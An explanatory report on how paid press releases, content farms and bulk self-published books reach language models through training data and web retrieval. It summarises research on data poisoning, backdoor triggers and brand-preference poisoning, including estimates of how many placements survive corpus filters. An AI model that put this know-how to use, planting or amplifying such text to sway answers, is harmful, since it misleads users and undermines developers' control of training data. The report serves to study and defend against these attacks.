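# Paid publishing channels and what language models say: press-release wires, content farms and bulk-published books

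## What are paid publishing channels, and how does their text reach a language model?

A paid publishing channel is any outlet where payment, rather than an editor's judgement, determines whether a text appears. Examples include press-release wires and content farms, and platforms for self-published books work similarly. Publishers have long written such pages partly for search engines. The pages now also reach large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. These models are trained on text from the web and can look up web pages while composing an answer.

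*How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes how a book's author paid about US$80 for a press release that called the book, *Get Found*, "bestselling". Hundreds of sites republished the release, including those of the Associated Press, Yahoo and the Globe and Mail. When the consultant Edward Sturm then searched Google for bestselling books on search-engine optimisation, the book's subject, AI Overviews, the generated summary in Google's search results, recommended *Get Found* and cited copies of the release.

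### Press-release wires

A press-release wire charges clients to send their announcements to partner sites, which republish them. Republishing one text on many sites is called syndication. Most clients are companies or their PR agencies, but political campaigns and state media, such as the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, also buy releases. PR Newswire, one of the largest wires, reports that it distributes more than 325,000 releases a year through a network of over 82,000 outlets.

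Prices depend on reach and length. According to *PR Newswire pricing in 2026* (Flour, 2026), a guide from a company that sells PR software, PR Newswire's latest public prices start at $355 for 400 words sent to one US state and $850 for the whole country. Its rival Business Wire starts at $475, and EIN Presswire at $149. Bulk buyers pay less. EIN Presswire's *Discounted packages include bonus credits* (2026) offered seven releases for $499, about $71 each, and twenty for $999. That offer was a press release, and a country-music radio station's website has a copy.

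Copies of a press release often appear on unexpected sites. OtterlyAI, which sells software that tracks how often AI answers mention a brand, put out two releases in September 2025 and later found copies on Yahoo Finance, Business Insider's markets pages, a Bahraini business site and a Kansas television station's site. Some wires sell placement on named sites. In Newswire's *Get National Media Exposure Starting Today*, the $399 package includes Digital Journal, the $659 package includes AP News, and the $965 package includes Yahoo and Nexstar, a chain of local television stations. The text can appear on these outlets' sites without any of their journalists having read it. As Flour notes, the fee buys distribution, and reporters still decide whether to cover the announcement.

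The wires do run checks. EIN Presswire's *Editorial Guidelines* (2025) provide for a review before distribution and exclude verifiably untrue or misleading content, plain advertisements, health supplements and stock tips, among other things. Many of the rules, however, concern form and legal risk. An organisation may state its position on a public issue if the release presents it as an attributed quotation, so a contested claim can pass review as somebody's opinion. Sturm told Phan Nay that fact checkers at the wires catch egregious lies, but they evidently did not count the claim "bestselling" as one.

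Press-release wires now openly market themselves as a way to reach machines. PR Newswire promised clients in one announcement that their stories would be "foundational for every audience, human or machine".

### Content farms and paid articles

A content farm is a site or network that mass-produces cheap pages for search engines to find. Setting one up costs little. A reporter at 404 Media spent $365.63 on an AI-written technology news site, including the fee for a freelancer hired through the marketplace Fiverr. The site published dozens of articles within a week with no further effort from the reporter.

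Many site owners sell space for whole articles as well as for advertisements. A guest post is an article that an advertiser writes or commissions for someone else's site, usually to get a link back to its own. A sponsored article works the same way but is supposed to carry a label. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* (2026) analysed about 257,000 sites on a marketplace for such placements. A post cost an average of $295 direct from the site and $461 through a vendor. BuzzStream rated 96% of the sites as low quality, and about two in five had no estimated visitors from search. More than 39,000 sites were in the marketplace's news category. BuzzStream earns its money from a competing kind of publicity, so its quality ratings need some discounting, but the prices are probably a fair guide.

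Crawlers can fetch pages that no one visits, and some vendors in China have built a business on this. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces a network that places promotional articles on three platforms where ordinary users can post. A client pays a vendor, the vendor's accounts publish the article, and copies appear on other platforms, often within the hour. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the network's accounts had a median of nine followers. Tang and colleagues attribute about 466,000 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts. They inferred nearly all of this from posting patterns and wording, because the only articles they knew to be paid for were the two they had ordered themselves.

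Paid posts can be very cheap. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) paid one vendor $14 to publicise a research topic they had made up, and received 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes. A single purchase cannot establish a typical price, but it suggests that little checking goes on. Before that, Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and on 18 of them review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Only the site's owner checks a guest post, and the owner also collects the fee.

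### Bulk self-published books

Books fit the definition of a paid channel more loosely. Amazon's Kindle Direct Publishing, the largest self-publishing platform, charges nothing to upload a title and instead takes a share of each sale. The author, or whoever commissions the author, pays to produce the text. Language models have made this very cheap, so AI-written titles have multiplied.

Amazon screens uploaded books against its content rules but does not edit them or check their claims. In September 2023, it limited authors to three new titles a day and began requiring publishers to tell it when a text is AI-generated. Readers do not see this disclosure.

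The finished book is sold in Amazon's national stores and, if the author chooses, through other booksellers and library suppliers. Because most of the text is available only after purchase, a web crawler finds just the description, a sample and perhaps some reviews. Full texts reach language models through collections that researchers or companies assemble. An early one, BookCorpus, consisted of thousands of free books from the self-publishing site Smashwords. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it, and Google used it for BERT.

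### The training route and the retrieval route

Text from any of these channels can enter answers through the model's training data or through a search tool that fetches the text when somebody asks a question.

Training starts with a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which a model first learns to predict words. Many developers build theirs largely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps a text must pass through to enter the corpus. The paper studies comments planted on other people's pages, but a press release faces the same obstacles once it is online. A crawler must reach the page, and some site owners block crawlers. Software then extracts the plain text and discards menus and other boilerplate. Filters drop pages that are too short,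 too repetitive or in the wrong language, a classifier scores the rest for quality, and another filter removes duplicates. The inclusion probability is the chance that a text placed on the web ends up in the finished corpus. Syndicating a press release to a hundred sites gives the crawler a hundred chances to find it, but the duplicate filter is designed to remove such copies.

Pretraining on the corpus produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not yet behave like an assistant. Instruction tuning, a later round of training, teaches it to answer requests. Whatever the press release contributed is spread across the numerical weights the model uses to predict words, not stored as a file.

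Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence. The system rewrites the question as one or more search queries, a search engine returns candidate pages, a ranking component scores them for relevance and credibility, and the model writes an answer from the selected passages, normally with links. Paid text is most likely to be retrieved in a data void, a subject or search phrase on which little reliable material exists, because a few pages can make up most of the search results.

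Text reaches a model much faster through retrieval than through training. A page that goes online today can affect a trained model only after the developer has built a new corpus, trained on it and released the result, which takes months and often more than a year. Liu and colleagues saw one AI search service cite an article from their $14 purchase within an hour. In their other tests, the first citation, if there was one, took between a day and more than five days.

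Text learned in training also lasts longer than retrieved text. It stays in a model's weights for as long as anyone uses that model, and because Common Crawl keeps its old crawls, a later model can learn from a page its owner has since deleted. A retrieved page matters only while the search engine indexes it and ranks it highly, so a change to the ranking can end its influence overnight.

A claim is therefore harder to remove when a model learned it in training than when it retrieves it from the web. A developer can train a model further so that it stops repeating a claim, but Graf and colleagues warn that undoing the effect of bad pretraining data may require retraining from scratch. By contrast, a search company can quickly block a page or a whole domain. Even with retrieval, an outsider who wants a false statement gone has difficulty, because every syndicated copy is a separate page on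 somebody else's site. *Can You Pay to Remove Negative Info From ChatGPT?* (2026), from the PR trade site Everything-PR, reviewed eight brands in the reputation business and found guarantees of removal from the web, but none that covered AI answers.

The same text can reach a model by both routes, and readers can rarely tell from an answer's wording which route a claim took. Researchers who want to isolate what a model learned in training therefore have to turn web search off.

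### Names for the practice

Generative engine optimisation, or GEO, means writing and placing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or repeat it. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2024 paper, *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which dealt with how the owner of a page might rewrite it to make it more visible in generated answers. The term now also covers the work of agencies that publish on a client's behalf across many sites. It applies to both honest and dishonest methods, from a manufacturer tidying up its product pages to a vendor inventing customer reviews.

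The term "data poisoning" carries a judgement, because it means placing text in a model's data to change the model's behaviour against the interests of its developer or users. Security researchers mostly use the term for training data, but popular usage is looser. In March 2026 China's national broadcaster showed that some organisations had mass-published sponsored articles, fabricated product reviews and invented expert credentials to influence chatbots. According to an article from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, Chinese media call this "poisoning" the AI, although much of it works through retrieval and leaves the model unchanged. The article quotes a researcher, Yao Jinxin, who compares the practice to "contaminating the materials it consults".

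LLM grooming, a related political practice, is the mass publication of propaganda for language models to pick up rather than for people to read. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, brought the term into use in 2025 when it described a network of pro-Russian websites.

All these practices are meant to influence what a model asserts. In this report, a "model belief" is a claim that a model asserts consistently across differently worded questions; the term implies nothing about inner experience. One answer that echoes a press release does not count as a model belief, because the model may not repeat the claim when someone rephrases the question.

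### Presence, memorisation, citation and changed answers

People who report that paid text has "got into" an AI system may mean any of four outcomes, and they often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The text may be in a model's pretraining corpus, which researchers can check directly if the developer has released it. But a corpus holds an enormous number of pages, and Graf and colleagues point out that inclusion alone does not show that the text affects the model's behaviour.

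A model may also have memorised the text, meaning that it can reproduce long stretches of it. Researchers test for this with a memorisation probe, in which they give the model the start of a known text and check whether it produces the rest. Repetition in the training data makes memorisation more likely, which is one reason syndication matters. However, a model may be able to complete a press release word for word and still contradict it when someone asks an ordinary question about its subject.

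Citation happens in retrieval, when an answer lists a page among its sources. Companies that sell AI visibility like to report citations, which are easy to count. Liu and colleagues treat citation as separate from use, because a system can link to a page and use almost nothing from it, or repeat a page's claim without linking to it.

The most important outcome, and the hardest to demonstrate, is a change in what the answer asserts. Demonstrating it requires an estimate of what the system would have answered without the text. Researchers can ask the same questions before and after publication, or plant a phrase or number that exists nowhere else and check whether it appears in the answers. With small models, they can also train two versions that differ only in whether the training data included the text. Sturm's search for bestselling books included no such comparison. Google's system cited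 the release and recommended *Get Found*. The release probably contributed a good deal to that recommendation, but a single search cannot rule out that the system would have recommended the book anyway.

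## How much paid text survives into training data?

Developers throw away most of the text that crawlers collect. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a corpus that Google researchers made by cleaning the English pages from a single crawl in April 2019. Cleaning reduced the text from about 1.4 trillion tokens (words and punctuation marks) to 156 billion. About a third of the pages survived, often with some lines removed.

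Paid text goes through the same kind of cleaning. How much of it survives must largely be inferred, because most studies of the filters do not measure press releases or content farms separately. The closest measurement is of comments that people leave on other people's web pages.

### Crawling and text extraction

Common Crawl cannot fetch every page it knows about, so it decides how much of each site to crawl mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely links connect a site to the rest of the web. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.08 across 5.7 million sites) between how fully Common Crawl covers a site and how many of the site's pages pass a strict quality filter. Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages of most sites. The good pages it had missed were concentrated on sites it had barely crawled,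 many of which belonged to news publishers and scholarly repositories.

A copy of a syndicated press release on a big news site, for which the client may have paid extra, could therefore be less likely to enter the archive than a copy on an obscure partner site. Ostendorff did not track press releases, so this is only an inference from averages. If a hundred copies are online, however, the crawler will probably find at least one. It is less likely to find a new content farm, because few other sites link to it.

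Many fetched pages contain little usable text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that 58% of the archive's 194.9 billion page captures were successful and yielded at least 500 characters. A 400-word press release is several times longer than that minimum.

Extraction software such as Resiliparse or Trafilatura keeps a page's main text. Press releases, guest posts and content-farm articles are normally the main text of their pages, so they should come through nearly whole. The main exception is text that loads through JavaScript, which is missing because Common Crawl saves the HTML that a server sends but does not run the scripts in it.

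Programmatic advertisements, which ad networks insert automatically while a page loads, fail to reach training data for this reason. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million ad slots on about 330,000 archived pages and found that 93% were empty placeholders and none held a text advertisement. They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a browser that runs scripts. Three quarters of the slots held frames from other sites, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6% held text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray code. Even a crawler that ran scripts would therefore not have collected the advertisers' words.

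Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles because the site's owner controls what appears in them, so their result does not extend to such articles. A sponsored article is usually ordinary page text, so a crawler should capture it as easily as any other article.

### Language and rule-based filters

C4 includes only pages that a language detector rated at least 99% likely to be English. Its filters removed lines that had fewer than three words or no closing punctuation mark, pages with fewer than five sentences, and any page with a word from a list of obscenities. Newer pipelines use more statistics. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists a page's length, the share of its words in capitals, and how much of it consists of repeated runs of five, six or seven words.

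A press release should pass such tests easily because it is several hundred words of complete sentences in standard English, and the wire service has already checked its form. But C4's punctuation rule would probably remove the headline, the contact details and the line that names the issuer, since these rarely end in a full stop. The corpus would then keep the release's claims without some of the signs that a company had issued them.

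Rules against repetition are more likely to catch old-fashioned content farms, which repeat search phrases, but some of their pages still get through. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), a study of ten open corpora, found large collections of pages in C4 that consisted of the same keywords in different orders, probably written for search engines. These rules will rarely catch articles from modern farms that use a language model, because the sentences are fluent and varied.

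Whether paid text passes a language filter depends on the market it was written for. A Chinese promotional article has almost no chance of entering an English corpus but a reasonable chance of entering a Chinese one.

### Deduplication

Exact deduplication removes a page only when its text is identical to another page's. Fuzzy deduplication also removes near-copies, which it finds by comparing overlapping runs of words. Developers differ in which they use. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026), for example, applies exact deduplication across its whole collection.

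The difference matters a lot for syndicated releases because partner sites add their own headings, disclaimers and links to related stories, and extraction software will not always remove them all. Exact deduplication would probably miss many copies of a release, while a fuzzy filter should catch most of them. *What's In My Big Data?* offers some indirect support. C4 contained no exact duplicates but did contain clusters of near-identical pages, including pages from a phone-lookup site that differed mainly in the number listed. In RedPajama, an open imitation of the data behind Meta's first Llama model, about half of all documents were duplicates.

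Deduplication normally keeps one copy of each text, so even a perfect filter would leave one copy of a press release and cancel only the extra weight it gains from syndication. Repeated crawling can restore some of that weight. Common Crawl often archives the same page in several months, and a developer who removes duplicates only within each month's crawl will keep a copy from each of those months.

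### Quality scoring

A classifier, a small model trained to recognise the kind of text the developer wants, scores the remaining pages. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two widely used classifiers. The one from DCLM, an open project on training data, scores pages by how closely they resemble a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. The other, FineWeb-Edu, predicts how educational a larger model would rate a page.

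Wettig and colleagues sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats. Press releases fall under organisational news, and keyword-stuffed pages under spam and advertisements. Both classifiers increased the share of encyclopaedia-style articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer pages, so other formats lost share, probably including press releases. A content farm that publishes tutorials and explainers may do better. The DCLM classifier might even favour its articles if a language model wrote them, because they would resemble GPT-4's answers. Wettig and colleagues did not test paid articles, so these are guesses based on which formats gained share.

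These classifiers score a page's text regardless of who published it. Ostendorff notes that production pipelines use little other information about a page's source beyond lists of blocked domains. A press release should therefore score about the same on the Associated Press's site as on a local television station's, so paying for the better-known name should make no difference at this step.

A high quality score also doesn't mean that a page is accurate. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter, with a quality score about 300 times the minimum for its topic. The score covered the whole page, so it may have been high mostly because of the article around the comment. A press release doesn't need a surrounding article to raise its score, because it already reads like the news copy that such filters were designed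 around.

### Synthetic rewriting

Some developers now train models on web pages that a language model has rewritten in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects planted text. They inserted several kinds of material into pages that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting almost eliminated the strange-looking material. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, word-for-word repetitions of a question in 1.0%, and trigger phrases, meant to set off harmful answers later, in 6.7%. But plain claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

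A press release consists almost entirely of plain claims, so most of its content would probably survive as well. Rewriting it in an encyclopaedic style may also remove the sales language that would have let a reader or another filter recognise it as promotion.

### The HALFLIFE estimate

Graf and colleagues combined these steps into an analysis called HALFLIFE, which estimates the inclusion probability of text that an outsider adds to existing web pages:

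P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the chance that a page lets outsiders add text. The second is the chance that the added text survives crawling and extraction. The third is the chance that the page then passes the developer's filters.

To estimate how much comment text survives into training data, researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments in the archived pages with test messages averaging about 38 words, rather than posting on live sites. They then ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, the open corpus that the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo 3 models. The following numbers apply their rates to a million crawled pages.

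| Step | Share that passes | Pages remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes English-language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, so the full calculation is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. A deduplication filter made no difference, because each comment was on a different page.

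The number of pages someone must try is the number of documents they want in the corpus divided by this probability. For 250 documents, that is about 190,000 pages, which an automated commenting program could plausibly attempt. Graf and colleagues chose 250 because Alexandra Souly and colleagues had found in 2025 that this many documents could plant a hidden trigger in a model.

They also point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3. That comparison slightly overstates the attacker's reach, because getting to 0.13% would take a comment on every page that has a comment system, and in a larger scan fewer than a quarter of such pages let people post without an account. A short comment also contains far less text than an encyclopaedia article. The estimate depends on one developer's filters, and other pipelines may be stricter or looser.

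The filters seem to have responded mainly to the pages and very little to the planted messages. Pages with their original comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, not far above the 5.5% for pages with planted messages. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise the messages over several rounds to help them pass, but survival did not rise significantly.

Someone who buys a placement skips the first factor, because the site's owner has agreed to publish the text. If the other two factors stayed the same, the chance of inclusion would be 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, and 250 surviving documents would take roughly 6,300 placements. That 4% is probably too low for an English press release. The language step removed six pages in ten, presumably because most of them were in other languages, and an English release would almost always pass it. Without that step, the chance is about 10%, which reduces the number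 of placements needed to about 2,600.

Two factors make paid text less likely to survive. Graf and colleagues started from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, whereas a newly bought page still has to get into the archive. Deduplication is also far more likely to remove syndicated copies than scattered comments. These figures use rates from a different kind of page, so they can only suggest an order of magnitude. Nobody appears to have published a HALFLIFE estimate for press-release wires.

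### DFRLab's audit of Common Crawl

*Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, provides direct evidence that a paid release has reached a model. DFRLab's researchers searched Common Crawl for material from Russian and Chinese influence operations, then ran memorisation probes on Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. They used a base model because instruction tuning tends to hide what a model has memorised.

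The clearest example from paid publishing is a press release that CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, issued through PR Newswire in March 2023, shortly before President Biden's second Summit for Democracy. It announced *The Legacy of War*, a documentary on the twentieth anniversary of the Iraq War. Llama reproduced the release almost verbatim and still gave the documentary's correct title when the researchers changed the model's settings.

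A model probably could not do this without having trained on the text, but it could have learned from the copy on PR Newswire, on a partner site or on CGTN's own site. DFRLab does not report how many copies Common Crawl held, so the case cannot show how much syndication contributed.

Llama could also supply phone numbers and web addresses that had appeared in announcements by Chinese PR firms. One example came from Press Advantage, another press-release service. These details are weaker evidence about press releases, since a firm's own website would normally list them too. They do show that contact information can survive some developers' filters, even if C4's punctuation rule would have removed much of it.

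The PR firms belong to a network that Google's threat analysts named Glassbridge in 2024. It republishes Chinese state media on sites that look like independent news outlets. Common Crawl had archived many of these sites, but every article page that DFRLab checked was missing its article text because the sites load articles through JavaScript. Probes for Glassbridge articles found nothing in Llama either. The same sites also host paid press releases, which Common Crawl captured normally because they do not depend on JavaScript.

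In January 2023, RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published an article repeating a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year, and DFRLab found that Llama could complete it almost word for word. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 captures from 2023 of pages on Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of the site's text.

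DFRLab attributes the RT result to repeated archiving, which fits research on memorisation. One text that appears 17 times is easier to memorise than thousands of texts that each appear once or twice. But Meta may have filtered out Reliable Russian News, or the model may have trained on its articles without memorising them. A failed probe doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

The audit's largest numbers concern the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish propaganda in many languages. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab thinks the site's sitemap, a file that lists its pages for crawlers, contributed to the increase. The site was growing much faster than its archived portion.

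DFRLab could not test whether any model had memorised these articles, because most of them appeared after December 2023, when Llama's training data ends. It still predicts that they "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on matters of Russian foreign policy, which goes further than the audit's evidence. Each monthly crawl contains about two billion pages, so 40,000 of them is a tiny fraction, and the Doppelgänger case shows that a large presence in the archive may leave no detectable trace. The prediction is more plausible for narrow subjects that few other people have written about.

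The audit has other limits, most of which DFRLab acknowledges. A page in Common Crawl may not enter any model's training data, because developers apply their own filters. DFRLab used Llama 3.1 405B because few developers release base models of that size, but the model was about two generations behind the leading systems when the audit came out. The researchers also picked their examples by hand and gave no overall success rate, so the audit shows that a wire release can pass through the whole pipeline, but not how often this happens.

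### Press releases in open corpora

Bloomberg chose to include press releases in the training data for one of its own models, and so published their exact share. *BloombergGPT* (2023), which describes this language model for finance, reports 9 billion tokens of press releases, or 1.21% of the training data, compared with 5 billion tokens of Bloomberg's own news and analysis. The company valued the releases because, together with official filings, they make up most of what a firm says in public. A developer of general-purpose models would have less reason to seek them out.

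Measured shares are harder to find for corpora built from web crawls. Dodge and colleagues ranked the websites in C4 by how much text they supplied. Google's patent site came first, and the top 25 also included Wikipedia, several newspapers, the document-sharing site Scribd and the stock-advice site Fool.com. Their discussion of the ranking does not mention press-release wires, but a wire further down the list could still supply a lot of text. *What's In My Big Data?* counted 15.7 million domains in C4, half of which contributed fewer than 1,000 tokens each, about the length of one or two press releases.

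Counting by domain would miss many paid releases, because a release on Yahoo Finance or a television station's website counts towards that site's total. Wettig and colleagues' format labels avoid this problem because they depend mostly on a page's content. But their organisational news category also includes blog posts by companies, universities and government agencies, so its size would overstate the share of paid releases.

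*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) drew on 537,413 English-language press releases distributed by PR Newswire, PRWeb and Newswire between January 2022 and September 2024. If each release entered a corpus the size of C4 once, together they would make up roughly 0.15% of its 365 million documents. Filtering would lower that share, while releases from other wires and years, and any syndicated copies that escaped deduplication, would raise it.

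The balance can be very different in languages with less text online. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports that individual news sites supply a significant percentage of the documents in some of its language collections. Its examples include regional sites of Radio Free Europe and Voice of America, both funded by the US government. These broadcasters do not sell placements, but a paid network that published heavily in one of those languages could probably reach a similar share with far fewer pages than it would need in English.

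## How much text does it take to change a trained model's answers?

A press release that makes it into a training corpus is one document among hundreds of millions, and by itself it will rarely change a model's answers. To study how much text it takes, researchers train their own models on data with known amounts of added text. Some results suggest that a few hundred documents are enough. Others suggest that the added text must make up a fixed share of the corpus, which at current sizes could mean hundreds of thousands of documents. Much of the gap arises because the researchers wanted the models to do different things.

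### Repetition and wording

Each time a model predicts a word during pretraining, the training software adjusts the weights to make the correct word a little more probable. A release that calls *Get Found* bestselling would slightly strengthen the link between the title and that word. Training on other text changes the same weights and can undo the adjustment. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts during pretraining and tracked the probability that the model gave them. That probability rose through many small updates, and each gain faded unless the fact appeared again in the training text.

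Early repetitions of a fact affect a model's answers more than later ones. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test with invented facts in models of 360 million parameters (the weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size). Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

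A model trained on one repeated sentence mostly learns the sentence itself. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared this with training on restatements, questions and answers, and implications of the same fact. Models that had seen only the repeated sentence scored 26 to 28 points lower when their answers were marked strictly rather than leniently, so they often had roughly the right idea but could not use the fact precisely. The gap was only 3 or 4 points for models trained on the varied examples.

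Varied wording probably helps because the claim is the only thing the texts have in common. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), word-for-word repetition improved results for about 20 exposures, after which they fell sharply. With paraphrases, results kept improving until about 40 exposures, but only in models with at least 7 billion parameters; at 1 billion, paraphrases made results slightly worse. A hundred copies of one release therefore probably do much less to change a large model's answers than a hundred articles that make the same claim in different words, even if deduplication removes none of the copies.

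### Competing text

A claim also has to compete with whatever else the corpus contains on its subject. If a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data, the probability it gave to a claim would be

P(claim) = n / (n + m)

where n is the number of texts that make the claim and m is the number that give a different answer. Fifty releases against 950 contradicting texts would give the claim a probability of 5%. With no contradicting texts, the same fifty would give it 100%.

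Real models follow this rule only loosely, but competition between answers clearly matters. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports a test of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Four models with up to 4 billion parameters were trained on two conflicting answers to the same questions. They gave each answer a probability of 0.34 to 0.43, compared with 0.60 to 0.66 for an answer with no conflicting alternative.

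*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. Simple arithmetic can explain part of this. If half the texts are right and the rest are split evenly among N different errors, a model that matches frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/N. Syndicated releases avoid this split because every copy contains the same claim.

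Training on unrelated text can also weaken a model's memory of a claim. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into training data up to 256 times each. A model with 8 billion parameters memorised them less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. Smaller models had lost the texts by the end of training if they appeared only in the first quarter, but retained more than usual if they appeared in the last quarter. Someone who pays for a press release can't control at what point in training a model will process it.

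### The 250-document result

The figure of 250 documents that Graf and colleagues used in their estimate for web comments comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The figure applies to backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and generally gave larger models proportionally more data. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly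 degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other tests, one in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German and one in which a trigger added during fine-tuning made models comply with harmful requests.

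This result does not show that 250 press releases can change a model's answers about a subject, though many people read it that way. Ordinary text does not contain the trigger, so nothing else in the corpus competed with the poisoned documents. The model also had to learn only one association, between the trigger and nonsense. A press release about a company's safety record competes with news reports and official findings about the same company. To change the model's answers about that record, the release must also affect responses to questions that share none of its wording.

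Souly and colleagues took their pretraining measurements before any instruction tuning and did not test whether the backdoors would survive it. They also left open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

Even for triggers, the number of poisoned examples needed is not completely fixed. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German trigger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports similar limits in fine-tuning models to answer a user called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples in the data, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Adding more clean examples weakened the effect at 500 poisoned examples, but at 1,500 it remained substantial even with 400,000 clean examples.

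Wei and colleagues' finding that a larger corpus dilutes inserted text seems to conflict with Souly and colleagues' finding of a fixed count. Part of the explanation may be that Wei and colleagues kept the model the same size, while most of Souly and colleagues' models grew along with their data. Larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions, which would offset the dilution. But Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the data for their two smallest models, with little effect. Another explanation may be that a trigger with no competitors is easier to learn than a biography.

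### Brand preferences

Experiments that change a preference without a trigger are closer to what a buyer of paid text would want. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. In one version, the poison was invented conversations in which an assistant always preferred one product to a rival, such as HP printers to Epson, or got a factual comparison wrong. They used 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs.

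The models still leaned towards the planted answers after instruction tuning and a further round of training on preferred responses. One 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave false areas for both. But Zhang and colleagues planted a lot of text, 100 million tokens in total or about a million for each pair compared. Because each pair had only 40 different training questions, each conversation probably appeared hundreds of times in training. They also report success with planted text at 0.001% of the training data, but only for a trigger that makes the model produce gibberish. They did not test preferences below 0.1%.

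Graf and colleagues tested lower poison rates in a training experiment that accompanied their work on web comments. They used three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they wrote 60 short exchanges that favoured the first company on grounds such as cost or safety. They put 40 into the training data, repeated as often as the poison rate required, and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to a statement that favoured the first company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

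Clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so they showed little preference. The table gives the change from the clean model, in percentage points, at three of the five sizes.

| Model | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million, base | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 65 million, after instruction tuning | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 260 million, base | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 260 million, after instruction tuning | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
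| 1.3 billion, base | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |
| 1.3 billion, after instruction tuning | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

At the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, the largest base model shifted almost four times as much as the smallest. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so that rate meant roughly 26,000 poison tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Runs with similar numbers of poison tokens gave similar results. About 260,000 moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points, and about 284,000 moved a 709-million-parameter model by 11.1. In the base models, the amount of poison seems to predict the shift better than its share of the corpus does, although larger models may also learn more from each token.

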